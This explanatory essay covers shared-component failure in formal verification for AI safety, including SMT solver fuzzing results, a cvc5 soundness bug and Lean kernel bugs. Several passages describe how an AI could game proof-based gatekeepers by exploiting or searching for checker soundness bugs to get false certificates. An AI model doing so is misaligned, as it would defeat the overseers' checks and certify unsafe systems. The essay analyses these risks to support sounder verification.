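# Common-mode failure when an accredited proof checker, specification or world model is flawed

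## What a certificate rests on, and what common-mode failure means

Common-mode failure is the failure of many systems at once from a shared cause. For example, two pumps that back each other up will both stop if they share a power line and it fails. Certificates, which are official statements that a system meets a stated requirement, can fail in the same way. If many certificates rest on one method of checking, an error in that method removes the support for all of them.

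The problem matters for AI safety because several researchers want to certify AI systems by mathematical proof. Formal verification means proving that a program or machine meets a requirement, and engineers already use it on computer chips, operating systems and cryptographic code. The proofs are often too long for a person to read, so a program called a proof checker checks every step against fixed logical rules and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

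A certificate of this kind has a standard form: system S satisfies specification P in world model M, and checker C accepted the proof. P formally states what the system must or must not do, and M formally describes the environment within which the proof holds. C, P and M are separate from S, so thousands of different systems can use the same ones. An accredited component is a checker, specification or world model that an authority has approved for certifying other systems. Everyone who relies on an accredited component is exposed to its errors.

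### A speed limit for a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm works beside people and its tip must never move faster than 0.25 metres per second. The controller, S, reads the speed every hundredth of a second and cuts the motor's power when a reading is above 0.23. The world model, M, contains two assumptions: the arm gains speed at no more than 2 metres per second squared, and it stops gaining speed the moment the power is cut. The specification, P, is |v| ≤ 0.25, where v is the velocity of the tip. The proof is that the arm gains at most 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 metres per second between two readings, so an arm moving at 0.23 at one reading is moving at 0.25 at most by the next, when the controller can cut the power.

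Now suppose the checker has a soundness bug, an error that makes it accept something false. A programmer sets the cut-off at 0.24 by mistake, so the arm can reach 0.26 and no valid proof exists. The checker still accepts a proof with an invalid step, and the arm gets a certificate for a false theorem.

If the checker is sound but the specification is wrong, the result looks much the same from outside. The engineer who wrote P left out the absolute value, writing v ≤ 0.25 instead of |v| ≤ 0.25. Velocity is negative when the arm swings backwards, so an arm moving backwards at 2 metres per second meets the specification. The proof is valid and the theorem is true, but the theorem doesn't establish the intended speed limit.

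C and P could also both be fine while M is wrong. When the arm swings a heavy load downwards, gravity raises its real acceleration to 5 metres per second squared. The gain between readings is then 0.05, and the tip reaches 0.28. Rechecking the proof will never reveal this, because the proof is correct for the machine M describes, which differs slightly from the one on the factory floor.

These errors have to be found in different ways. A second checker may catch a bad proof, but to find an error in a world model, somebody has to measure the arm. A specification is harder to test, though one method that takes little effort is to try it on systems already known to be bad. Google DeepMind did this when it used AI agents to prove properties of the Signal messaging protocol, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which retells a report by Ars Technica.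 Older versions of Signal with known, long-fixed flaws failed the verification, as they should have. The proofs cover parts of the protocol but not the rest of the app.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to establish its conclusion about the real system. It includes C, P and M, the logical axioms, the hardware that runs the checker, and the correspondence between S in the theorem and the machine actually deployed.

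### A flaw, a certificate without support, an unsafe system

When a shared component turns out to be wrong, people easily confuse three claims that each need their own evidence: that the component has a flaw, that a given certificate has lost its support, and that a given system is unsafe.

Suppose the checker mishandles very large whole numbers. The robot arm's proof contains no such numbers, so its certificate is still supported, and anyone who doubts this can run the proof through the corrected checker. Another manufacturer's proof may depend on the faulty rule, in which case its certificate no longer gives anyone a reason to believe the claim. That manufacturer's arm may still be safe, because there may be a different, valid proof of the same theorem, or the arm may have a wide margin that the proof never needed. To call the arm unsafe, somebody has to show that it can exceed the limit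 where a person could be standing.

It can go the other way too. An arm that drops heavy objects on people is dangerous with its speed certificate entirely intact.

The 2026 kernel bugs in Lean, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking proofs), were flaws in a component, and whether any theorem depended on them is a separate question. In 1979 the US nuclear regulator shut five reactors because an error in a safety calculation had undermined the support for the claim that they were safe, although nothing had broken. Acting on lost support seems defensible, but an authority that does so will sometimes stop machines that were safe all along.

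### Ten void certificates, or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 certificates are in force and each has a 1% chance of being void, meaning it has no valid support. If these chances are independent, the number of void certificates follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. The chance that more than 30 are void is below one in ten million. The chance that none are void is about 1 in 23,000, so an inspector can safely expect to find a few.

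If all 1,000 certificates instead depend on one component with a 1% chance of a flaw that voids them all, the expected number of void certificates is still 10. But there is a 99% chance that none is void and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The standard deviation is about 99.5, √1,000 times as large as with independent failures.

Real arrangements lie between the independent and fully shared cases. If ρ is the correlation between any two certificates, n their number and p the chance that any one is void, the variance of the number void is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The independent case has ρ = 0 and the fully shared case has ρ = 1. When n is large, even a small correlation greatly increases the standard deviation, which here rises from 3.1 to 10.4 at a correlation of 0.01. A flaw may also affect only some of the certificates. If one proof in five uses the faulty rule, 200 certificates fall and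 800 stand, provided that records show which proofs used it.

The spread matters even if the average stays the same, mostly because it affects what people can do afterwards. If a regulator withdraws ten certificates, the owners can switch to other machines, but if 1,000 are void there may be no other machines to switch to. Auditing is also less useful, because inspectors who re-run 500 proofs on the same checker and find nothing wrong have learned almost nothing about the checker.

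The comparison somewhat understates the case for sharing, because it keeps the chance of a flaw at 1%. A component that a thousand users depend on should get more scrutiny than a thousand private ones. If that brings the chance of a flaw down to 0.1%, the expected number of void certificates drops from 10 to 1, and the chance of losing all of them is 1 in 1,000. Many people would accept that trade, but whether they should depends on how much worse it is to lose every certificate at once than to lose the same number a few at a time.

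### Where the proposals come from

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that powerful hardware should be unable to run any program that lacks a proof that it is safe. They built on proof-carrying code, from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a specification. AI would discover algorithms and write them as proof-carrying code, and a global industry standard would stop hardware and operating systems from running anything else. They compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before a company may sell it. For AI, society would agree on the safety standards and the hardware would enforce them automatically.

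Whoever mandates the check also has to decide which checker and which specifications to accept. This is effectively accreditation, though neither this paper nor its successor sets out a scheme for it.

This design depends on trusting a few parts. People keep control of the specification, with AI help. AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". Nobody needs to understand the AI system or its proof, only the specification and the checker. The checker can be very small. The one for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python.

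That is a good argument that a flaw is unlikely, but it has no bearing on how many certificates would fail if there were one. Tegmark and Omohundro write that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. This is true of mathematics, but a checker is a program on a chip, and in practice everything depends on what it accepts. They recognize the physical side of the problem, writing that the core of security rests on "the hardware that checks proofs", for which they want tamper detection and ideally a proof of its own.

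Their strongest argument for proof is also a reason to worry more about a shared checker. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful hostile AI may well find one. The same AI could look for a false proof that the checker accepts. The example above, with its 1% figure, treats a flaw as an accident that might not affect anything, but an attacker searching deliberately could find and exploit a bug that honest users would never hit.

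To save time, Tegmark and Omohundro propose that the operating system record which proofs it has checked, so that each program goes through the checker only once. Fixing a flawed checker does not remove the acceptances already recorded, so someone has to clear them separately.

Eight months later, 17 researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, published a broader framework. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier covers more than a proof checker does, since it may also give an upper bound on the probability of harm. For formal proofs, the paper repeats the point that a checker can be a few hundred lines of code.

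They are more guarded about the world model. People must be able to trust that it is correct, so it should ideally be interpretable, and its relevant parts should be open to audit or to monitoring while the system runs. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. In their example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is 1,000, that probability is about 90%.

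For one system this is a sensible discount. For 1,000 systems that share the model, it leaves open whether about 100 of them fail in scattered places or all of them fail together one time in ten. The framework allows a set or a distribution of world models instead of a single one, which helps if the set contains a good model. Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n, have a combined rate of at most 1/n² if their failures are independent. Failures are not independent when they come from a flaw in a shared component.

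Sharing also helps make the scheme affordable. The paper argues that once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist, developers can verify each new system at a much lower cost. This is probably right, and it gives developers a financial reason to all use the same few components.

The paper proposes monitoring the system at run time for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and handing over to a trustworthy backup system if they appear. It also suggests permitting the system to run only for a limited time before it is verified again. These measures are useful, but a monitor that compares the world with M will not detect that P left out an absolute value. The paper adds that guaranteed safe AI might help build the backup systems, but if it does so with the same checker and specification, the backup inherits the flaw. Neither paper's main text gives a procedure for withdrawing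 certificates after an error in a shared verifier or specification.

Critics have mostly attacked the world model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's remark that the relevance of a safety proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply defending the position paper, responds to objections by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, among others. One commenter on that post calls it "risible" to claim that useful, sound approximations of the world are feasible, and adds that run-time monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. The feasibility objection is serious, but the monitoring objection seems weaker, because the guarantee was always conditional on M, and monitoring is how operators would learn that the condition had failed.

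### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity, 2025 and 2026

The largest public attempt to build such tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed it at first. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers", an arrangement close to the one in the two papers. In April 2025, nine British teams were working on quantitative guarantees for AI in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

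In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that ARIA had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team and would expand the verification toolkit, because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected. He hoped that AI companies would train their models to write code with "a proof verified by a trusted kernel". The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant whose check determines whether a proof is accepted. He argued that this feedback is much harder for a model to game than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case. His argument depends on the kernel being sound, since the same training would reward a model for finding a soundness bug.

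In 2026 Nora Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became technical advisor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page also records that the agency cancelled a planned second round of work on physical systems and moved its applications towards cybersecurity. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely".

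Ammann writes in the thesis that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the trusted base concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people need to audit those carefully. The programme calls for a database that stores a theorem only after a check, so that everything in it is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". Adding entries would not require rechecking old ones, which makes the database fast but also means that an error in the checker could affect a great many stored theorems. The thesis leaves open the problem of how a regulator could come to accept a vendor's proof and be sure that it concerns the system actually on sale.

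Work elsewhere is at the research stage too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas and describes formal world models as "challenging to construct". In February 2026, the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme on AI components with proof-based assurance, according to Daigle's *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (2026).

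No government or standards body is known to accredit checkers, specifications or world models for deciding which AI systems may run. Because there is no record of such a regime failing, the evidence has to come by analogy from fields where many users already depend on one solver, standard, safety code or chip. These analogies may understate the risk in some ways and overstate it in others. Most of the flaws in those fields were honest mistakes, and few of them faced anything like an AI that produces proofs in bulk and might gain from a false one, so the record may make shared components look safer than they would be here. It may also make recovery look harder, because a computer can recheck a stored proof with far less effort than it takes to recheck a grounded aircraft.

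## Wrong answers from SMT solvers, found by fuzzing

Many program verifiers hand the hardest part of a proof to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula about numbers, strings or other data is true for at least one set of values. The solver then does the job of C, the proof checker, and it is far larger than the 300-line checker for Metamath. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5 (formerly CVC4), the two main solvers in program verification. Since 2019, researchers have used fuzzing, which means running a program on very large numbers of automatically generated inputs, to find hundreds of errors that made one of these solvers give a wrong answer.

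### From "unsatisfiable" to a certificate

A verifier proves a property by looking for a violation and failing to find one. For the robot arm, let v be a speed reading at which the controller leaves the power on, and let g be the speed the arm gains before the next reading. The verifier sends the solver this formula:

v ≤ 0.23 and 0 ≤ g ≤ 0.02 and v + g > 0.25

The largest possible value of v + g is 0.25, so no values satisfy all three conditions. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the verifier accepts this as proof that the arm never exceeds the limit.

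With the mistaken cut-off of 0.24, the values v = 0.24 and g = 0.02 satisfy the new formula, because they add up to 0.26. A correct solver returns "satisfiable" with those values, and the verifier rejects the controller. A solver with a soundness bug might return "unsatisfiable" instead. The verifier can't distinguish this from a correct "unsatisfiable", so it certifies an arm that can exceed its limit.

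The opposite mistake usually does much less harm. If the solver wrongly answers "satisfiable" for the safe controller, the verifier reports a violation that doesn't exist, and an engineer loses a few hours investigating it. The solver also has to supply values for v and g, and anyone can substitute them into the formula and see that they don't satisfy it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is a claim about every possible value, and by default the solver supplies no evidence for it that anyone could check.

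There are exceptions. Engineers sometimes use a solver to confirm that their assumptions don't contradict each other, and then "satisfiable" is the reassuring answer. A false alarm can also lead to a false proof if somebody exploits it deliberately. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes Equifuzz, a fuzzer for commercial tools that check whether a hardware design is equivalent to a program. Companies rely on these tools when they sign off designs. Equifuzz constructs a program and an equivalent design, then gives both to the tool. When the tool wrongly reports that they differ, it often displays the incorrect output it has calculated for the program. Donaldson's team could often then use the tool to produce a false proof that the program gives that output.

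Queries about real programs are harder to check by eye than the one about the arm. Shah and colleagues give an example from Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A function goes through a list and keeps a number, ub, that should be at least as large as every element. Verus can't prove this alone, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every pass. Here the invariant is that ub is at least as large as every element seen so far. Verus turns this into three queries, which check that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the final claim.

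For the second query, Verus assumes the invariant for the elements before position i, defines the new ub as the larger of the old ub and element i, and adds the claim that the invariant now fails. For it to fail, some element j up to position i must be larger than the new ub. The old invariant rules this out if j comes before i, and the definition of the new ub rules it out if j equals i. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, so the pass preserves the invariant.

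Different parts of the solver introduce j, apply the invariant to it, split the cases and do the whole-number arithmetic. An error in any of them could make the solver rule out a case that is actually possible. Nobody is likely to spot a wrong answer by reading the full query, which is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds many axioms about lists and other standard structures.

### How a fuzzer recognizes a wrong answer

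A fuzzer can generate millions of formulas, but finding bugs also requires a way to tell which of the solver's answers are wrong. Testers call this the oracle problem. One solution is to give the same formula to two solvers. If Z3 returns "satisfiable" and cvc5 returns "unsatisfiable", one of them has a soundness bug.

The formulas still have to reach unusual parts of the code. *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024), a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, describes OpFuzz, which replaces an operator in an existing formula with another that accepts the same types of data. One original formula correctly states that for every whole number a there is a whole number b with 2b ≠ a. OpFuzz changed ≠ to =, which made the formula state that every whole number is even. CVC4 correctly answered "unsatisfiable", but Z3 answered "satisfiable".

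OpFuzz can't make a formula longer, so the same group built TypeFuzz, which creates new expressions out of pieces of the old formula. Park, Winterer and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Type-Aware Mutation for Testing SMT Solvers*, give an example that produced the more dangerous kind of error. The original formula concerns a string x:

−to_int(x followed by x) > 0

The function to_int turns a string of digits into a number and returns −1 for any other string. TypeFuzz chose the first x for replacement and needed another expression that yields a string. It picked from_int, which turns a number into a string, and filled it with the 0 that already appeared in the formula. This gives the string "0", and the new formula is:

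−to_int("0" followed by x) > 0

If x is "a", the combined string is "0a", which isn't a number, so to_int returns −1. The left side is then 1, which is greater than 0, so the formula is satisfiable. CVC4 got this right, but Z3 answered "unsatisfiable". Anyone relying on Z3 would have had a "proof" that the expression is never positive, and might have left out the code that handles non-numeric strings.

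Comparing solvers only works for features that both support, and it misses any error they have in common. A fuzzer can avoid these limits by building formulas whose answer it already knows. Winterer's first method, semantic fusion, joins two formulas that are both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable. Take x > 0 and x > 1 as the first formula, and y < 0 and y < 1 as the second. Both are satisfiable. The fuzzer introduces z = x + y, so it can write x as z − y and y as z − x wherever it likes. One possible result is:

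x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

This formula looks quite different from the originals, but x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1 satisfy it. A solution is guaranteed to exist without the fuzzer having to solve anything, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong.

Semantic fusion can only make changes of this kind. *DIVER* (Kim, So and Oh, 2023) allows any change that preserves one known solution. It starts with a formula and a solution to it. For example, the formula 0 ≤ y and x = 2 + y has the solution x = 3 and y = 1. DIVER replaces the first y with (y − 1)/x, which equals 0 at that solution, so the first condition still holds and the new formula must be satisfiable. Most random changes would destroy the solution, so DIVER first works out how far each part of the formula can vary and mostly changes the parts that can vary most.

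DIVER can therefore test functions that exist in only one solver. In one case it added a string function that cvc5 supports and Z3 doesn't. cvc5 answered "unsatisfiable" although the known solution still satisfied the formula. Comparing the two solvers would not have revealed the bug, because Z3 could only return an error message.

Random testing can also miss errors on very simple formulas. Winterer and Su (2024), in *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration*, used a tool called ET to go through the smallest formulas in order. One formula required a whole number a such that tan(sin(sin(a))) > a. The value a = −1 works, since the left side is then about −0.923, but cvc5 answered "unsatisfiable", an error that no user, unit test or earlier fuzzer had caught.

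### What the campaigns found

Winterer's thesis covers five years of testing with all of his group's tools, from July 2019 to July 2024. The tools found 1,825 distinct bugs in Z3 and CVC4/cvc5. Of these, 483 were soundness bugs, 395 in Z3 and 88 in CVC4/cvc5. The rest include crashes, slow performance and "satisfiable" answers with a solution that doesn't satisfy the formula. By the time of the thesis, developers had fixed 1,333 of the bugs, including 349 soundness bugs.

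The table lists the campaigns for which a count of soundness bugs is available. The first four are of historical interest, since most of the bugs they found have been fixed.

| Tool | Testing period | Solvers | All bugs | Soundness bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang (semantic fusion) | nine months | Z3, CVC4 | 76 reported, 62 confirmed | 39 |
| OpFuzz (operator swapping) | about a year | Z3, CVC4 | 1,254 reported, 963 confirmed | 312 |
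| TypeFuzz | January to September 2021 | Z3, CVC4 | 237 reported, 189 confirmed | 18 in CVC4's default mode alone |
| DIVER | four to five months per solver | Z3, cvc5, dReal | 25 new, 21 confirmed | 12 |
| CAST | 90 days, results presented in 2026 | Z3, cvc5 | 42 found, 33 confirmed and fixed | 12 |

The soundness column mixes two kinds of error. Winterer counts wrong answers in both directions, so some of his 312 are only false alarms. Kim and colleagues count only a wrong "unsatisfiable", so all 12 of DIVER's errors can lead a verifier to certify an unsafe program. A later talk, *Semantic Metamorphic Testing for Finding Bugs in SMT Solvers* (Kim, So and Oh, 2025), divides DIVER's other 13 bugs into nine wrong solutions and four crashes.

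How long a bug survives matters as much as how many there are, because every proof made in the meantime is suspect. The worst case that Park and colleagues report is an error in CVC4's handling of strings. The formula that exposed it is satisfiable if, for some z, two nested text replacements can turn the first z characters of "A" into "B". Setting z = 0 works, but CVC4 answered "unsatisfiable". The bug was already present in version 1.5, released in July 2017, and TypeFuzz found it almost four years later. Several campaigns had been fuzzing string formulas since March 2019, some of them exclusively, and all had missed it. DIVER found a two-year-old logic error in CVC's string reasoning.

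In a newer study, Winterer and Su ran 61 releases of Z3 and CVC4/cvc5 from a six-year period on the same eight million small formulas. Recent versions gave fewer wrong results, and neither solver had failed on a string formula for many releases. This is good evidence that fuzzing solvers and fixing the bugs found works, though the study covers only small formulas, and fuzzers had already reported many of the errors behind the old failures.

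But new code introduces new bugs. CAST runs automatically as developers change a solver, and picks tests that exercise the changed code. It found 12 soundness bugs in 90 days, about one every seven or eight days. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used a language model to read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate formulas for recently added features. It reported 45 bugs of all kinds in Z3 and cvc5, of which developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. An authority accrediting a solver would probably do better to approve a fixed release with few features than to follow every update, though the string bug shows that a stable release can contain an error for years.

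These counts don't measure the chance that a particular proof is wrong. Fuzzers deliberately produce strange formulas, and 17 of the 25 bugs DIVER found appear only with at least one non-default option. Verifiers also use a narrow range of solver features. Shah and colleagues found that between 91% and 97% of the queries they collected avoid strings, nonlinear arithmetic and other features that their own solver lacks. Semantic fusion found most of its soundness bugs in strings and nonlinear arithmetic, so a typical program proof is at less risk than the totals suggest. Some risk remains, because OpFuzz found soundness bugs in almost every part of Z3.

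Donaldson argues that people should treat verification tools as critical software, since a defect can undermine the guarantees they are meant to give. In a footnote, however, he writes that he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous the bugs are. His doubt seems reasonable for honest users, because a false certificate requires both an unsafe program and a solver bug that happens to hide the fault, and the two will rarely coincide.

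It is less reassuring when something searches for proofs on a large scale. As Shah and colleagues point out, if Z3 can't solve a query, the programmer rewrites it before committing the code. The search stops at the first "unsatisfiable", whether or not it is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to verify an unsafe program has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a bug that lets it through. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false proof. An AI system that makes 100,000 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 9.5%, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. A system that did intend to cheat could run a fuzzer or, if the accredited solver was out of date, look up old bugs in the public issue trackers.

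### How far one bug reaches

Shah and colleagues say that three widely used verifiers, Verus, Dafny and F*, are built around Z3. The verifiers' developers have tuned how they write formulas to suit Z3. If Z3 wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" when handling features that all three use, the error could therefore affect otherwise unrelated operating-system components, storage systems and cryptographic code. Donaldson notes that Amazon Web Services has used Dafny heavily in production.

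TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a bug in the SMT solver cvc5 that came to light in early 2026. TBTL makes a verifier for zero-knowledge programs and found the bug while testing that verifier on a collection of programs. Zero-knowledge programs let someone prove a claim, such as being over 18, without revealing the data behind it. They run as systems of equations over a finite field, a number system that wraps around at a large prime. A verifier adds an equation or inequality that states a violation, then uses the solver to check whether the whole system has a solution.

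These equations often split a number into binary digits, as in b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂. If each of the n digits is 0 or 1, the sum is at most 2ⁿ − 1. One of cvc5's finite-field solvers, the split solver, therefore returned "unsatisfiable" whenever such a sum had to equal 2ⁿ or more. This rule is correct for binary digits, but the code applied it before checking that the variables were limited to 0 and 1.

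TBTL reduced the failure to a single equation, 2a + b = 4. Nothing limits a and b, so a = 0 and b = 4 is a solution. The split solver treated a and b as binary digits, which would make 2a + b at most 3, and answered "unsatisfiable". One equation like this could make a large system appear to have no solution. The verifier would then report that no violation was possible, whatever the program did.

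The fix moved six lines of code so that the check on the digits came first. One of the split solver's original authors approved it, and it went into cvc5 on 27 February 2026. The split solver comes from a 2024 paper, so the error may have been there for up to two years.

TBTL lists four tools that depend on cvc5 to reason about zero-knowledge programs: Picus, CirC, CertiPlonk and its own NAVe. Of these, only NAVe and Picus (at least its open-source version) use the split solver. To find the certificates at risk, someone would need to know which tool, solver version and settings produced each one, and then rerun the affected queries. TBTL warns that several of the systems built on this technology protect hundreds of millions of dollars, but it names no deployed program that a tool wrongly certified.

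The fuzzing papers described above don't identify a published verification result that had to be withdrawn because of a solver bug either. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because the campaigns tested solvers on artificial formulas and weren't designed to recheck published proofs.

Re-running old proofs is also not straightforward. Donaldson explains that an SMT-based proof can fail or time out after a change that makes no logical difference, such as renaming a variable. A new solver version can have the same effect. If an authority replaced a faulty solver and re-ran every proof, some would fail because the new search went differently, even though the programs were correct. Someone would have to repair those proofs before anyone could distinguish them from proofs that had depended on the bug.

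### Solvers that output a proof

The main remedy is for the solver to output a proof whenever it answers "unsatisfiable", and for a small separate program to check that proof. If the checker is sound and covers every step, a bug in the solver can cause a missing or rejected proof, but not an accepted proof of a wrong answer. In the cvc5 case, a checker that required a justification for each step would have rejected the step from 2a + b = 4 to a contradiction, because no valid justification exists.

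Checking solver proofs is not yet mainstream practice. Shah and colleagues write that "program verifiers do not check solver proofs". Z3 has its own proof format, which leaves out detail and doesn't cover all of the solver's features. cvc5 can write proofs in several formats, some with better coverage than others. Producing a proof also takes time, sometimes because the solver has to switch off its shortcuts.

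Shah and colleagues built a smaller solver, Sundance, to make this cheaper. It has 13,612 lines of code, and every part of it communicates by adding logical clauses to a common list. The proof is mostly a record of that list, so writing it adds very little work. They measured the share of queries that each solver could settle within 60 seconds, on queries that use only features Sundance supports:

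| Solver | Verus (new test set) | Dafny | F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 without proofs | 99.8% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Z3 with proofs | 97.7% | 66.5% | 97.7% |
| cvc5 with proofs | 95.3% | 69.8% | 54.9% |
| Sundance with proofs | 90.2% | 73.7% | 56.7% |

The first row is near-perfect because all the queries come from projects already verified with Z3. When Z3 also has to produce proofs, few more Verus and F* queries time out, but almost a third of the Dafny queries no longer finish in time. If a serious Z3 bug forced a switch to another solver, these figures suggest that cvc5 could quickly confirm most of the Verus queries but would leave about 30% of the Dafny ones and 45% of the F* ones unresolved. A program is verified only when all of its queries succeed, so the share of programs verified would probably be lower still, though more time and some rewriting would help.

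Sundance's developers made these measurements themselves, so independent results would be useful. They checked the proof behind every "unsatisfiable" answer Sundance gave in the evaluation, and all the checks succeeded except one, which ran out of time. However, the checker, Valido, can call other SMT solvers to confirm individual steps about arithmetic or equality. Those questions are much smaller than the original query, which lowers the risk, but relying on a solver to answer them puts it back into the trusted base. If that solver were Z3, an error in its arithmetic could go undetected in both the original run and the check.

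Other checkers avoid this, though each has its own assumptions. *PICID* (2025), on verifying neural networks, uses Carcara, which has far less code than the network verifier whose proofs it checks. Nobody has formally verified Carcara itself. *Lean-SMT* (2025) compares two ways of checking cvc5's proofs. Ethos, a checker written in C++, received 21,541 proofs in the evaluation, and its users must trust both its kernel and a long list of proof rules written for it. The other tool, also called Lean-SMT, rebuilds each proof inside the proof assistant Lean and takes at most about ten times as long as Ethos on most problems. Both tools check every step except "holes", where cvc5 gives a conclusion without a detailed justification. An authority that relied on cvc5's proofs would have to reject any that contained a hole.

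Even a complete proof covers only the formula the solver received. The verifier must also translate the program into that formula correctly and add only true axioms. Fuzzing has found bugs in this layer too. Donaldson describes fuzzing campaigns against both the verifier and the compiler of Dafny. He considers compiler bugs especially insidious because, if the compiler silently produces wrong code, the proof remains valid for the source program but not for the compiled code.

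Rebuilding the proof in Lean replaces cvc5 with Lean's kernel in the trusted base. The kernel is much smaller than a solver, but every Lean user relies on the same one, and the 2026 bugs were in it.

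## Kernel bugs in Rocq and Lean, 2025 to 2026

In the proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), the kernel checks every finished proof. A bug anywhere else should at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects. In 2026, people working with AI models repeatedly found bugs in the kernels and used those bugs to prove false statements.

Major mathematical claims now depend on Lean's kernel. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, with its results written out in full in Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's Lean proof of the theorem is 13 million lines long. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so anyone who believes the theorem on this evidence is relying on the kernel,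 and on somebody having stated the theorem correctly.

### Why only the kernel has to be right

Lean users seldom write out every step of a proof. They call tactics, which are programs that search for the steps, and an AI model may write the rest. A tactic can be long, complicated and full of bugs without making proofs less trustworthy, because it has to express its result in Lean's core language for the kernel to check.

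Lean and Rocq verify proofs by type checking. Many programming languages give every piece of data a type and reject a program that, say, adds a number to a piece of text. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the pair in the opposite order. The kernel works out the function's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

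Isabelle and HOL Light, two other proof assistants, treat a theorem as a kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create. Each function applies one rule of logic. A tactic must call these functions to make a theorem, but it can call them in any order.

Both designs leave developers with one program to get right, the kernel, instead of hundreds. But if a kernel accepts a proof of False, the name logicians use for a statement that has no proof, it can be made to accept a proof of anything. Suppose it accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by the speed v of the robot arm from the earlier example gives 0 = v, which means that the arm never moves and so stays below 0.25 metres per second. This proof doesn't depend on the arm's controller, so it would work even if the arm had none.

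If 0 = 1 is a theorem, then so is every statement Q, whether or not Q is about numbers. "0 = 1 or Q" is then a theorem, because an "or" statement needs only one true side. Ordinary arithmetic also proves that 0 ≠ 1, which rules out the left side and leaves Q.

A kernel bug is therefore more useful to someone trying to get a false theorem accepted than a typical SMT solver bug, which gives wrong results only on the formulas that trigger it. As with any flawed checker, the checker's acceptance is still evidence for proofs that don't rely on the bug.

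### The record before 2026

Kernels had a good reputation, though their records varied. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on a checker of that name, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, during its entire release history. The developers of Rocq (formerly Coq) keep a public list of critical bugs in stable releases, which was more than 800 lines long by version 8.20. This contrast is weaker evidence of a difference between the kernels than it seems, because a project that documents its bugs carefully will look worse than one that doesn't, and Rocq is much older.

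An earlier version of the same paper, *Lean4Lean* (2024), explains why a good test suite isn't enough to establish that a kernel is sound. Testing is best at catching errors that occur often, but soundness bugs are rare and tend to be in places where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. Someone who didn't think of an error while writing the kernel probably won't think of it while writing the tests.

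In January 2012, Matthias Schmalz, who was writing a thesis at ETH Zurich, in effect asked the Isabelle mailing list whether soundness bugs mattered in practice. Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, replied that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs", but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

Mark Adams, who developed the prover HOL Zero and paid $100 to anyone who found a new way to make it unsound, agreed that users had bigger worries. But he thought Paulson's experience came from a small academic field. He predicted that if formal proof ever became big business, companies would outsource proofs to contractors, and some contractors would exploit soundness bugs to get paid. He compared people who dismissed this risk to people in the 1970s and 1980s who would have dismissed the idea that anyone would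 exploit computer security holes.

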